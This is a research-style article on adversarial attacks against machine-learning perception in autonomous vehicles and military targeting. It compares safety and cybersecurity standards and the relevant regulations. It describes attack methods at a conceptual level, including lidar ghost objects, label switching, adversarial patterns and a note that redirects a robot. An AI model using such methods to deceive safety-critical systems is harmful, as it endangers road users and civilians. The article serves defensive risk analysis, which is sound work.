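Zhang and colleagues found several other obstacles. Weather, lighting and not knowing the target's equipment all reduce an attacker's precision. One published attack uses false satellite positions to distort a moving car's lidar data, but calculating those positions requires data from that car's lidar, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have.

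Attackers must sustain an error because filters and trackers correct brief ones, and this is difficult. In one study of prediction software, causing an error for six frames in a row was much harder than causing it in one. Attacks on cameras, like those on lidars, are also harder when the object is close, because it fills more of the image and has more detail to fake or hide.

Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a self-driving system, but real driving software has more safeguards. Apollo, for example, uses the type of neural predictor that earlier attacks fooled, but only when another object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It also smooths objects' paths and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. One published attack makes prediction software expect a parked car to move, but Apollo would not have made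 a prediction for that car.

Some errors, such as a misread sign or a late detection, lead to a crash only if other traffic is in the wrong place at the time, so the attacker has to arrange that situation or wait for it.

Two effects reported in the survey help the attacker. Tracking and prediction can turn a small detection error into a large one, as on the longer lidar path. An error in the car's estimate of its own position can also spread to detection, prediction and planning, because all three depend on that estimate.

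### Overlooked attack paths

Zhang and colleagues used the graphs to identify 12 attacks that earlier research had largely overlooked. Several combine attacks on two sensors to defeat sensor fusion. Others place ghost objects where they would exploit a weakness in the planner. The researchers tried three of the 12 by inserting errors into recorded driving data.

In one trial, researchers switched the label of a nearby object between "car" and "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and, after half a second, discarded the car's track and its history. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the car had no predicted path, even though nothing had hidden it from the sensors.

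In another trial, a one-second delay in the lidar data made the fusion software miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In the third, an error of less than a metre in the car's position made the prediction software forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. These trials show that the errors can spread in this way, but not that an attacker could cause them on a road.

A fatal accident had already shown the danger of a car's software changing how it labels an object. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across the road at night. According to Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, the software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software had too little data to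 predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The official investigation reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

The Uber accident, which did not involve an attack, is evidence that changing labels can defeat the tracking in a real vehicle. An attacker would still need a way to change the labels at the right moment.

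### RAND's case for doubt

RAND researchers argued in 2022 that using adversarial patterns to hide objects from military AI is harder than academic research implies. They imagined a military searching for an enemy's valuable equipment in camera footage, radar images and intercepted speech. They did not cover decoys, and they assumed that the enemy couldn't break into the military's network, because an intruder with that access would have more destructive options.

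The patterns worked well on a computer. A simple network correctly classified 73% of small photographs. An attacker with an exact copy of the network could alter the pixels to reduce this to 8%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. An attacker who had to train a substitute network, with different data and a wrong guess about the design, still reduced it to 18%. The RAND researchers suggested that the substitute may have closely resembled the original because the photographs were so alike.

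In an outdoor test, researchers attached printed patterns to a Jeep, placed others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detection networks they targeted. Adding patterns to images digitally reduced detection almost to zero. In the drone footage, the patterns caused errors at 100 feet, where the networks detected one Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera couldn't capture the patterns clearly and they stopped working.

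Surveillance aircraft fly much higher, so RAND concluded that a pattern might have to be as large as a football field, which would rule out hiding a moving vehicle. The networks weren't ideal for the test, since none had a category for Jeeps and one often labelled the Jeep a building. But the height limit came largely from the camera's resolution, so it probably applies to other networks too.

RAND also calculated that a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would still expose the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, which is the time 100 frames take at 30 frames per second. If each frame is independent, the chance of staying hidden for ten seconds is 0.99^300, or about 5%. However, successive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one is likely to work in the next. The vehicle could therefore stay hidden for much longer than calculated, and be exposed for longer when the pattern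 fails.

The researchers simulated foot-wide metal reflectors in radar images. Adding a reflector's bright echo to each vehicle lowered the software's score for locating and identifying vehicles from 57% to 32%. Retraining the software on such images raised the score to 56%. Reflectors also make a place more conspicuous, which could prompt someone to send a camera.

The speech test compared an adversarial method with cruder changes. The software had to identify speakers from recordings in Mandarin Chinese:

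| Change to the recording | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated adversarial noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Ordinary static reduced the accuracy of speaker identification more than noise calculated by an adversarial method. Reducing the sampling rate, the number of sound measurements per second, had the largest effect. Even a 10% reduction, which a listener wouldn't notice, caused a large loss of accuracy. The comparison put the adversarial method at a disadvantage because it was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. The adversarial noise was also much harder to detect than the crude changes.

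These results are reassuring about calculated patterns but less so about the AI, which failed more often with static than with those patterns. Deliberately adding static is still a way of manipulating the data.

### What real attackers are free to do

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) criticized the assumptions researchers make about attackers. More than fifty papers on defences assumed that the attacker is given a randomly chosen input and can change it only slightly. Gilmer and his colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, but found no convincing example.

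The limits on a real attacker depend on the attacker's goal. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or add a border even if every viewer notices. A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone can show the camera anything.

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle, while specially designed stickers may not fool the car. Wind knocks signs over too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues accepted that a subtler attack might be easier to deny or go unnoticed for longer, but they saw this as an advantage that attackers could do without.

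One test of attacks that weren't limited to small changes used a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to handwritten digits. Changing the background freely while leaving the digit readable made the network get every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors. This required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts.

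In the simplest attack that Gilmer, Adams and colleagues considered, the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks, which can't be learned from records of accidental faults. In one comparison the researchers cited, a defended network was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

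### Replies to the sceptics

RAND's own report contains evidence that attacks improve. The speech attack RAND tested failed when the researchers played the altered recording into a microphone and transmitted it by radio. During the study, other researchers published FAKEBOB, a black-box attack on speaker recognition that succeeded in 70–100% of tests that played the audio over a loudspeaker. Such tests usually take place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone, so they don't prove the attack would work in the field. Lidar spoofing has also advanced from mostly stationary targets to cars moving at normal road speeds.

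Some newer attacks avoid one of the main obstacles RAND identified, because they don't require detailed knowledge of the target. For example, a written note can redirect a robot, but it must be legible to the robot's camera, so distance remains a problem.

Another reply is that an attack that works on one car may work across a fleet. A broken camera affects only one car, but a pattern that fools one car could fool others of the same model under similar conditions, because they usually run the same software. Ian Goodfellow gave some support to this reply in a separate view included in the 2018 paper he wrote with Gilmer, Adams and colleagues. He argued that the number of inputs that cause errors usually matters less than whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The case for fleet-wide attacks is still an inference, because the road experiments used individual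 cars.

Shared software also lets developers repair the whole fleet at once. RAND estimated that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and updating the software takes hours. How long it takes to notice the attack is much less predictable, since it depends on luck and on how often people check the system's output. An attacker can respond to the update with a new pattern.

If attacks are hard to notice, a lack of reports is weak evidence that none have happened. RAND pointed out that attacks that hide objects are especially hard to notice. If investigators recognized manipulation in only 2% of the cases in which it happened, for example, the chance that they would miss all of 50 independent attacks would be 0.98^50, or 36%.

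This reasoning is not evidence that hidden attacks are happening. It is also weaker for attacks that cause serious crashes, which investigators examine closely, than for attacks that make a car miss a sign at an empty junction.

### Why testing settles less

For accidental failures, a long enough test can set a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* random, independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, engineers can set this chance to 5%:

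(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After a million trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. Ten million such trials would lower the limit to about three in ten million. The trials have to be independent and represent the conditions in which the system will operate. A million video frames from one drive would not count as a million independent trials.

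Suppose that one in a billion equally likely road scenes makes a car miss a stop sign. A million random trials would produce no failures 99.9% of the time, and the limit of three in a million on the failure rate would be correct. But an attacker who finds the failing scene and can reproduce it at a junction can make every car with that software miss the sign.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, produced a real network with this problem. The network classified points in 500 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random points, which gives an upper limit of 1.5 errors in ten million. Yet a deliberate search found errors on the same spheres. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest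 two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Photographs have a more complicated structure than spheres, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that this geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Errors weren't inevitable even on the spheres, since a simpler network with enough training data learned to separate them perfectly. But the experiment shows that a network can pass 20 million random tests and still have errors that an attacker can find.

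Testers can search for failing inputs themselves, as an attacker would, and finding one shows that the system is vulnerable. If they find none, the result depends on how well they searched, and the 3/*n* formula can't set a limit on what a better attacker might find.

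## Hazard analysis and threat modelling compared

A driverless car's software detects an obstacle that isn't there. The car brakes hard, and the van behind runs into it. A faulty radar chip, a shadow or a person at the roadside with a laser could have caused the false detection. Engineers have a different standard for each of these causes, so they can assess the same crash in three different ways.

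### Crashes after sudden braking

Companies that operate self-driving cars on public roads in the United States have to report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, sorted the crashes in California in 2023 into four categories:

| Category | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% |
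| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% |
| Missed detection | 10% |
| Planning mistake | 7% |

Either a phantom obstacle or an overreaction to something real would explain the sudden stops in the largest category, so the qualification "possible" is important.

The comparison with human drivers is also weaker than it looks, because it uses the share of crashes that are rear-end collisions, not their rate. That share is about 30% for human drivers. If human drivers had 30 rear-end collisions and 70 other crashes over a certain distance, and self-driving cars had 30 of each over the same distance, the share for self-driving cars would be 50% even if they never braked for an obstacle that wasn't there.

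There is little evidence about what caused the crashes. Cummings supports the suggestion that shadows are responsible only indirectly, by citing a study of pothole detection with smartphones and another of takeover alerts in cars with driver assistance. No evidence connects any of the crashes with an attack. However, a laser attack would result in much the same crash report, with hard braking, an empty road and a collision from behind.

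### The phantom obstacle as an accident

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with hazards that arise when hardware or software malfunctions. Engineers first list the ways a function can go wrong. Brakes, for instance, can fail to act, act too late or act when they shouldn't. Engineers then imagine each malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate it on three scales:

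| Scale | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How serious the injuries could be | S0 to S3 |
| Exposure | How often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous | E0 to E4 |
| Controllability | How hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm | C0 to C3 |

Together, the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). If all three are 1 or higher, a total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

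For the phantom obstacle in city traffic, engineers might rate severity S2, because a collision at that speed could cause severe but probably survivable injuries. Exposure would be E4, because cars in a city have traffic close behind them for much more than a tenth of their driving time. If at least nine in ten following drivers could avoid the collision, controllability would be C2. The three ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B.

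A higher automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) requires more rigorous development and sets a stricter limit on hardware failures. For ASIL B, the limit is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Engineers then look for failure modes that could cause unwanted braking, such as a radar chip that keeps sending an old echo or a memory fault that changes a distance. If three independent components each cause unwanted braking twice in 100 million hours, the combined rate is six in 100 million hours, which is below the limit of ten.

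Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, also gave false obstacles a controllability rating of C2, but for a different reason. They assumed that the driver of the braking car might regain control. Their study covered automation levels 3 and 4, and the assumption doesn't fit level 4, where the car has to cope without help from a driver. They acknowledged this when they rated another hazard C3.

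If a shadow caused the braking, nothing in the car was broken. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, in which a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers look for the weakness, such as a detector that confuses dark patches with solid objects, and for the triggering conditions that expose it. They can then improve the detector or restrict where the car drives.

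Under ISO 21448, engineers set an acceptable rate of dangerous behaviour, rather than assigning an ASIL, and collect evidence that the car stays below that rate. If the target is no more than one phantom stop in 100,000 km, then by the 3/*n* rule the car would need to cover 300,000 km of representative driving without a phantom stop to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target.

The hardest part is finding triggering conditions that nobody has thought of. According to Cummings, designers had anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, which together caused only 17% of the crashes. The more common causes emerged after the cars were on public roads. Researchers had long known that sensors and software could report obstacles that didn't exist, so the surprise may have been how often this happened in traffic.

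### The phantom obstacle as an attack

Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, starts from an asset, which is something worth protecting. Here, the asset is the integrity of the car's lidar data. The damage scenario is that the car brakes without reason and a vehicle hits it from behind. Engineers rate the impact from negligible to severe, and injuries that would be S2 in a hazard analysis count as "major".

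Next, engineers work out an attack path, the sequence of steps that leads to the damage. In this case, it could be the one Zhang and colleagues considered more feasible, which uses a ghost car at medium range.

Engineers then rate how feasible the attack is. One method in the standard assigns points for five kinds of difficulty. This illustration rates the same attack before and after someone publishes a working method:

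| Difficulty | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to one week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 4 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 34 | 12 |
| Attack feasibility | Very low | High |

A total of 25 or more means very low feasibility, and 13 or less means high feasibility. Engineers combine feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a major impact for the same car has a risk of 1 if feasibility is very low and 4 if it is high.

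Finally, the manufacturer decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with another party such as an insurer, or accept it.

Pavlitska and colleagues rated a similar attack as medium risk with low feasibility, because monitoring could detect it. They stated that the ratings were their own judgement and were not based on incident data or an expert panel. Their attacker inserts an object that makes no sense in the scene, whereas a ghost car that moves like a real one would be harder for a plausibility check to reject.

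Some of their other ratings show how easily habits from hazard analysis carry over into threat modelling. They rated attacks with objects absent from the network's training data as medium feasibility because such inputs are rare. Rarity is a good reason to expect few accidents, but it doesn't make the object difficult for an attacker to build and place in front of a car.

The three analyses compare as follows:

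| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What could malfunction, and how dangerous would it be? | Which conditions could make a working system behave dangerously? | Who could cause the damage on purpose, and how? |
| Cause of the phantom | A faulty radar chip | A shadow | Laser pulses from the roadside |
| Result | An ASIL and a limit on hardware failures | A rate of dangerous behaviour to compare with a target | Ratings for impact and feasibility, and a risk value |
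| What it can miss | Dangers without a malfunction, and deliberate causes | Conditions nobody has found, and conditions someone arranges | Accidents, and attack methods the analysts don't know |

### How an opponent changes the ratings

Unlike a failure rate, a feasibility rating doesn't predict how often something will happen. The five difficulties in the points method measure what an attacker would need, but not whether anyone wants to attack. A lidar attack gets the same feasibility rating against an empty delivery vehicle as against a car carrying a head of state. Analysts have to judge motive separately, usually with little data.

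An attacker also makes the exposure rating unreliable. Suppose that hard braking would be fatal only in a situation that cars almost never encounter. The hazard is rated S3, E1 and C3, which adds up to 7, or ASIL A. But an attacker can wait for that situation or arrange it. If engineers rated the situation as common, exposure would rise to E4 and the level to ASIL D.

Lisova, Čaušević and colleagues, in *A Systematic Way to Incorporate Security in Safety Analysis*, analysed one hazard twice to find out how much an attacker would change the result. They chose an electronic accelerator, which replaces the cable between the pedal and the engine's throttle, and considered a car that speeds up by itself on a motorway:

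| | As an accident | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | "S3+" |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C1 | C1 to C3 |
| Safety level | ASIL B | ASIL D |
| Limit on hardware failures | One in 10 million hours | One in 100 million hours |

When an accelerator fault is accidental, the driver can easily regain control by braking, using the clutch or turning off the engine. An attacker who has broken into the car might disable the brakes first. The hazard analysis treats the accelerator fault and brake failure as independent, but an attacker could cause both.

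Lisova and colleagues added the plus sign because ISO 26262 has no severity rating above S3. They classified each connection by how many vehicles an attacker could reach through it. An attacker who needs physical access affects one vehicle, while one who uses a wireless connection to a wide network might affect many at once. Worn parts can also fail in many cars, but seldom at the same time.

The result shows a problem with using ASILs for attacks. ASIL D makes the limit on hardware failures ten times stricter, but a more reliable chip doesn't stop someone from installing false data on it. Lisova and colleagues therefore suggested basing the limit on hardware failures on the accident analysis alone. The higher level would still justify other measures, such as separating the accelerator software from the brake software and hiring testers to try to break in.

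Their example involves an attacker who changes the car's software or data. In the phantom obstacle case, a roadside attacker can reach only passing cars and can't disable the brakes of the van behind. But the attacker can wait until the van is too close to stop, which would raise the controllability class from C2 to C3 and the illustrative ASIL from B to C.

Attackers learn, so a threat analysis goes out of date even if nobody changes the car. For example, an analyst could reasonably have rated the opportunity to attack the lidar of a fast-moving car as poor until Sato and colleagues published their roadside experiments in 2025.

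After an accident, engineers can usually end the investigation once they have replaced the faulty part and confirmed that the failure rate has fallen. They have less reason to trust a repair made after an attack, because the attacker may look for a way around it. Engineers may still have to reopen a hazard analysis after a software update or the discovery of a new triggering condition, but they also have to revise a threat analysis when someone publishes a better attack or the necessary equipment becomes cheaper.

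### Could one safety analysis cover both?

If engineers worked out the consequences of every possible wrong input, they would seem to have covered attacks as well. If they then protected a car against all phantom objects, whatever their cause, they would not need a separate threat model.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, gives this view some support. It places adversarial examples in the same risk area as sensor noise and measurement errors, on the grounds that they reveal weaknesses in a model that matter even when nobody is attacking. For example, an engineer who finds that a sticker confuses a detector has also learned that dirt or graffiti might confuse it.

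No team can analyse every wrong input, so hazard analysts leave out the least probable ones. Suppose two independent faults each occur once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both occur in the same hour is one in 10 billion, so an analyst has good reason to ignore the combination. But if an attacker can cause both, the combination is as likely as the attack. A car with 30 inputs has 435 pairs of inputs and 4,060 sets of three, and a hazard analyst would discard most of them.

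An analysis organized around wrong inputs may also omit accurate ones, such as the image of a planted road sign with a written instruction.

A safety team may decide that attacks are outside its task. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) presents a method for arguing that an AI system is safe and applies it to a track detector for a driverless train. The method divides robustness into resistance to attacks and tolerance of natural variation. After considering how likely an attack was, the analysts set out to argue that resistance to attacks was not relevant to this detector. A team with expertise in safety, AI and the application would have to approve the argument, but security expertise is not on the list.

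The decision may have been right for that train, but it rested on a judgement about attackers, which is what a threat model is for. Safety analysts could avoid such judgements by treating every combination of inputs as possible, but then they couldn't decide which to deal with first. A shared analysis can cover consequences and vulnerabilities, but not the ranking of causes.

### Joint methods

*Impact of security on safety*, guidance by Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher published by the University of York, adapts a long-established safety method called a hazard and operability study, or Hazop. In a Hazop, a team examines each flow of data in a system and uses guide words, such as "no", "more" or "late", to think of ways it could deviate. The guidance adds guide words for security and brings security specialists into the team.

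They applied the method to an experimental self-driving vehicle, focusing on data entering or leaving its machine-learning software. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of the vehicle, because anyone can buy a car once it is on sale, study it and practise on it.

One entry in Bloomfield and colleagues' hazard log, the record of hazards and their causes, closely resembles the phantom obstacle. The vehicle made an emergency stop if its cruise control failed, and too many of these stops would be dangerous. The log listed an ordinary hardware cause and a malicious one together. They recommended checking that the camera was still sending images and that their quality was good enough.

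Listing the causes together makes it easier to notice that a proposed remedy handles only one of them. The recommended check would catch a dead camera, and perhaps one that someone had blinded with a bright light, but not a clear image of a forged sign. If the check triggered an emergency stop, an attacker could use it to stop the vehicle in the middle of a junction.

A white paper by a dozen carmakers and suppliers included an emergency stop among its "minimal risk" manoeuvres. *Safety and Security in Automated Driving*, a commentary on the paper by the security consultancy Shostack + Friends, called this surprising.

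Lisova and colleagues reviewed several other methods. SAHARA combines an ISO 26262 hazard analysis with a list of common types of cyberattack. The two analyses start separately, and the security findings then feed into the safety ratings. FMVEA adds deliberate threats to a table of component failures, but it covers only one cause at a time, which is a serious limitation when an attacker can change several inputs together. CHASSIS uses diagrams of how people could misuse a system, and its results depend heavily on the experts who draw them.

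STPA-Sec works in the other direction: analysts begin with a loss they want to prevent, such as a collision, and look for commands that could lead to it in certain conditions. For the phantom obstacle, the dangerous command is to brake hard while a vehicle is close behind. Analysts can then add a constraint, such as a second check before full braking, without first predicting who might cause the command. The method is therefore useful against attacks nobody has invented yet, though it doesn't show which attacks are most likely.

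Joint methods need regular revision. Bloomfield and colleagues recommended reviewing the hazard analysis periodically while the vehicle is in use, and whenever a safety-related component changes or new information about threats appears.

### Rules for vehicles and AI systems

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends vehicle safety engineering to machine learning. Pavlitska and colleagues considered it the most comprehensive guidance on the subject among the standards they compared. It recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. These measures are better suited to natural variation than to deliberate attacks.

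UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling cars in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and the certificate lasts no more than three years. The manufacturer must also assess the risks for each vehicle type, monitor for attacks after the sale and report to the authorities at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages and Sybil attacks. It sets no maximum probability of attack, which would be impossible to verify.

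The EU's AI Act also separates accidental and deliberate causes. Paragraph 4 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It mentions redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorized people who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

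*Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists tolerance of errors or faults and resistance to deliberate subversion as separate duties. Article 15(4) of the Act uses "robustness" for the first, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, uses it for the second when discussing Article 15. A developer's claim that a system is robust could therefore refer to either duty.

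A phantom obstacle could fall under paragraph 4 if a shadow causes it, or paragraph 5 if someone creates it with a laser. A developer has to design the system before knowing what will cause each incident, so the design has to satisfy both duties.

Article 15 doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

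| High-risk AI system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, including some for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products listed in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in products listed in Annex I, Section B, such as cars | No direct application |

The last row matters most for autonomous vehicles. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that only a few articles apply to Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them. The European Commission's *Article 109* page states that the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Article 15's requirements will therefore apply to carmakers only to the extent that vehicle regulations include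 them.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Autonomous machines in factories and on farms will follow the same indirect route as cars. By contrast, AI used as a safety component in an electricity grid comes under Annex III, so Article 15 will apply to it directly from December 2027.

### Deception in armed conflict

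The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military use. They are subject to the law of armed conflict, which permits a good deal of deception, such as camouflage, decoys and false signals. It prohibits pretending to have protected status, for example as civilians or medical staff, in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. A military that deploys an autonomous weapon therefore has to expect lawful attempts to deceive it, and probably some unlawful ones.

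This affects the legal review of new weapons. Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, states that have joined the protocol must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers generally consider the weapon's normal or expected use. Deception is a normal part of war, so tests in which nobody tries to fool the weapon don't represent its expected use, and a low error rate in them is evidence only about accidents.

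Reviewers also need to reopen a review when opponents learn new attacks. Amoroso and colleagues pointed out that a predictable and understandable system can abruptly stop being so under attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If a new attack can make an approved weapon unpredictable, the original approval isn't enough to show that the weapon meets this standard.

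Additional Protocol I also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it turns out not to be. With an autonomous weapon, a commander may have to take most of these precautions before launch. The ICRC recommends limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, as well as human supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Amoroso and colleagues would add best efforts to protect the weapon from attacks that exploit weaknesses engineers can't readily repair.

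Limits on place and time reduce the harm from both accidental errors and errors an opponent causes deliberately. A weapon that can operate for only ten minutes over an area without civilians can do less harm if someone deceives it. Other precautions depend on sensor data that no one has manipulated. For example, a rule that the weapon may attack only tanks doesn't protect a school bus if an opponent can make the weapon classify the bus as a tank.

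Suppose an opponent does this and the weapon destroys the bus. The opponent may be criminally responsible for the attack on civilians. The commander who launched the weapon might not have intended to attack civilians or had any reason to suspect the deception. The state that used the weapon could still be responsible, but it may be hard to hold any person on its side accountable. Critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap.

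After the first such incident, commanders will find it harder to claim they didn't know. Once they know that a certain pattern deceives the weapon, using the weapon again without new precautions could be reckless. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, although other courts may require more. The case is harder with the "known unknowns" that Holland Michel described, where a commander knows that the weapon will fail at some point but can't predict how.

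Amoroso and colleagues regarded vulnerability to deception as a further reason to keep people in control of decisions to attack. They argued that a human operator could act as a fail-safe, because a person would never make the mistakes that tiny changes to an image can cause in software. They favoured a precautionary approach with a high standard of human control, since these weaknesses are inherent in current machine learning and have no patch. They did not object to all autonomy, and noted that defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles are widely considered acceptable.

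The argument by Amoroso and colleagues works best when the operator can check the target independently. An operator who relies on the weapon's own software may receive both a false classification and a false explanation of it. In one experiment they cited, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The software still recognized the truck, but its explanation pointed to the cloudy sky and none of the truck's features. They acknowledged that attackers could also deceive systems that only advise people.

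In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved many more missiles than the system reported. His expectation about the size of an attack didn't come from the satellites. An opponent who wanted to deceive an officer like Petrov would try to make the false attack look realistic.

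Cummings also considers AI-enabled weapons extremely risky, but she argues that a ban would be impractical because they use the same AI as household devices and flight-path planning software. She instead proposes international testing standards and physical test ranges, because simulations alone would miss failures like those found in self-driving cars only on real roads.

The overlap with civilian technology is not a decisive objection to a ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the use of toxic chemicals as weapons but allows industry to use many of the same substances. A treaty could likewise prohibit certain uses of AI without prohibiting the software. Her case for physical testing is stronger, although her evidence comes from accidents. Testing on a range can reveal weaknesses, especially if a team tries to deceive the weapon, but an enemy could later invent a way to deceive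 a weapon that passed.

Cummings also believes that weapons move too fast for people to supervise them meaningfully. If she is right, an operator who formally approves each attack would be unlikely to notice a deception, and the protection that Amoroso and colleagues want would require militaries to slow the weapons down or use them in fewer situations.
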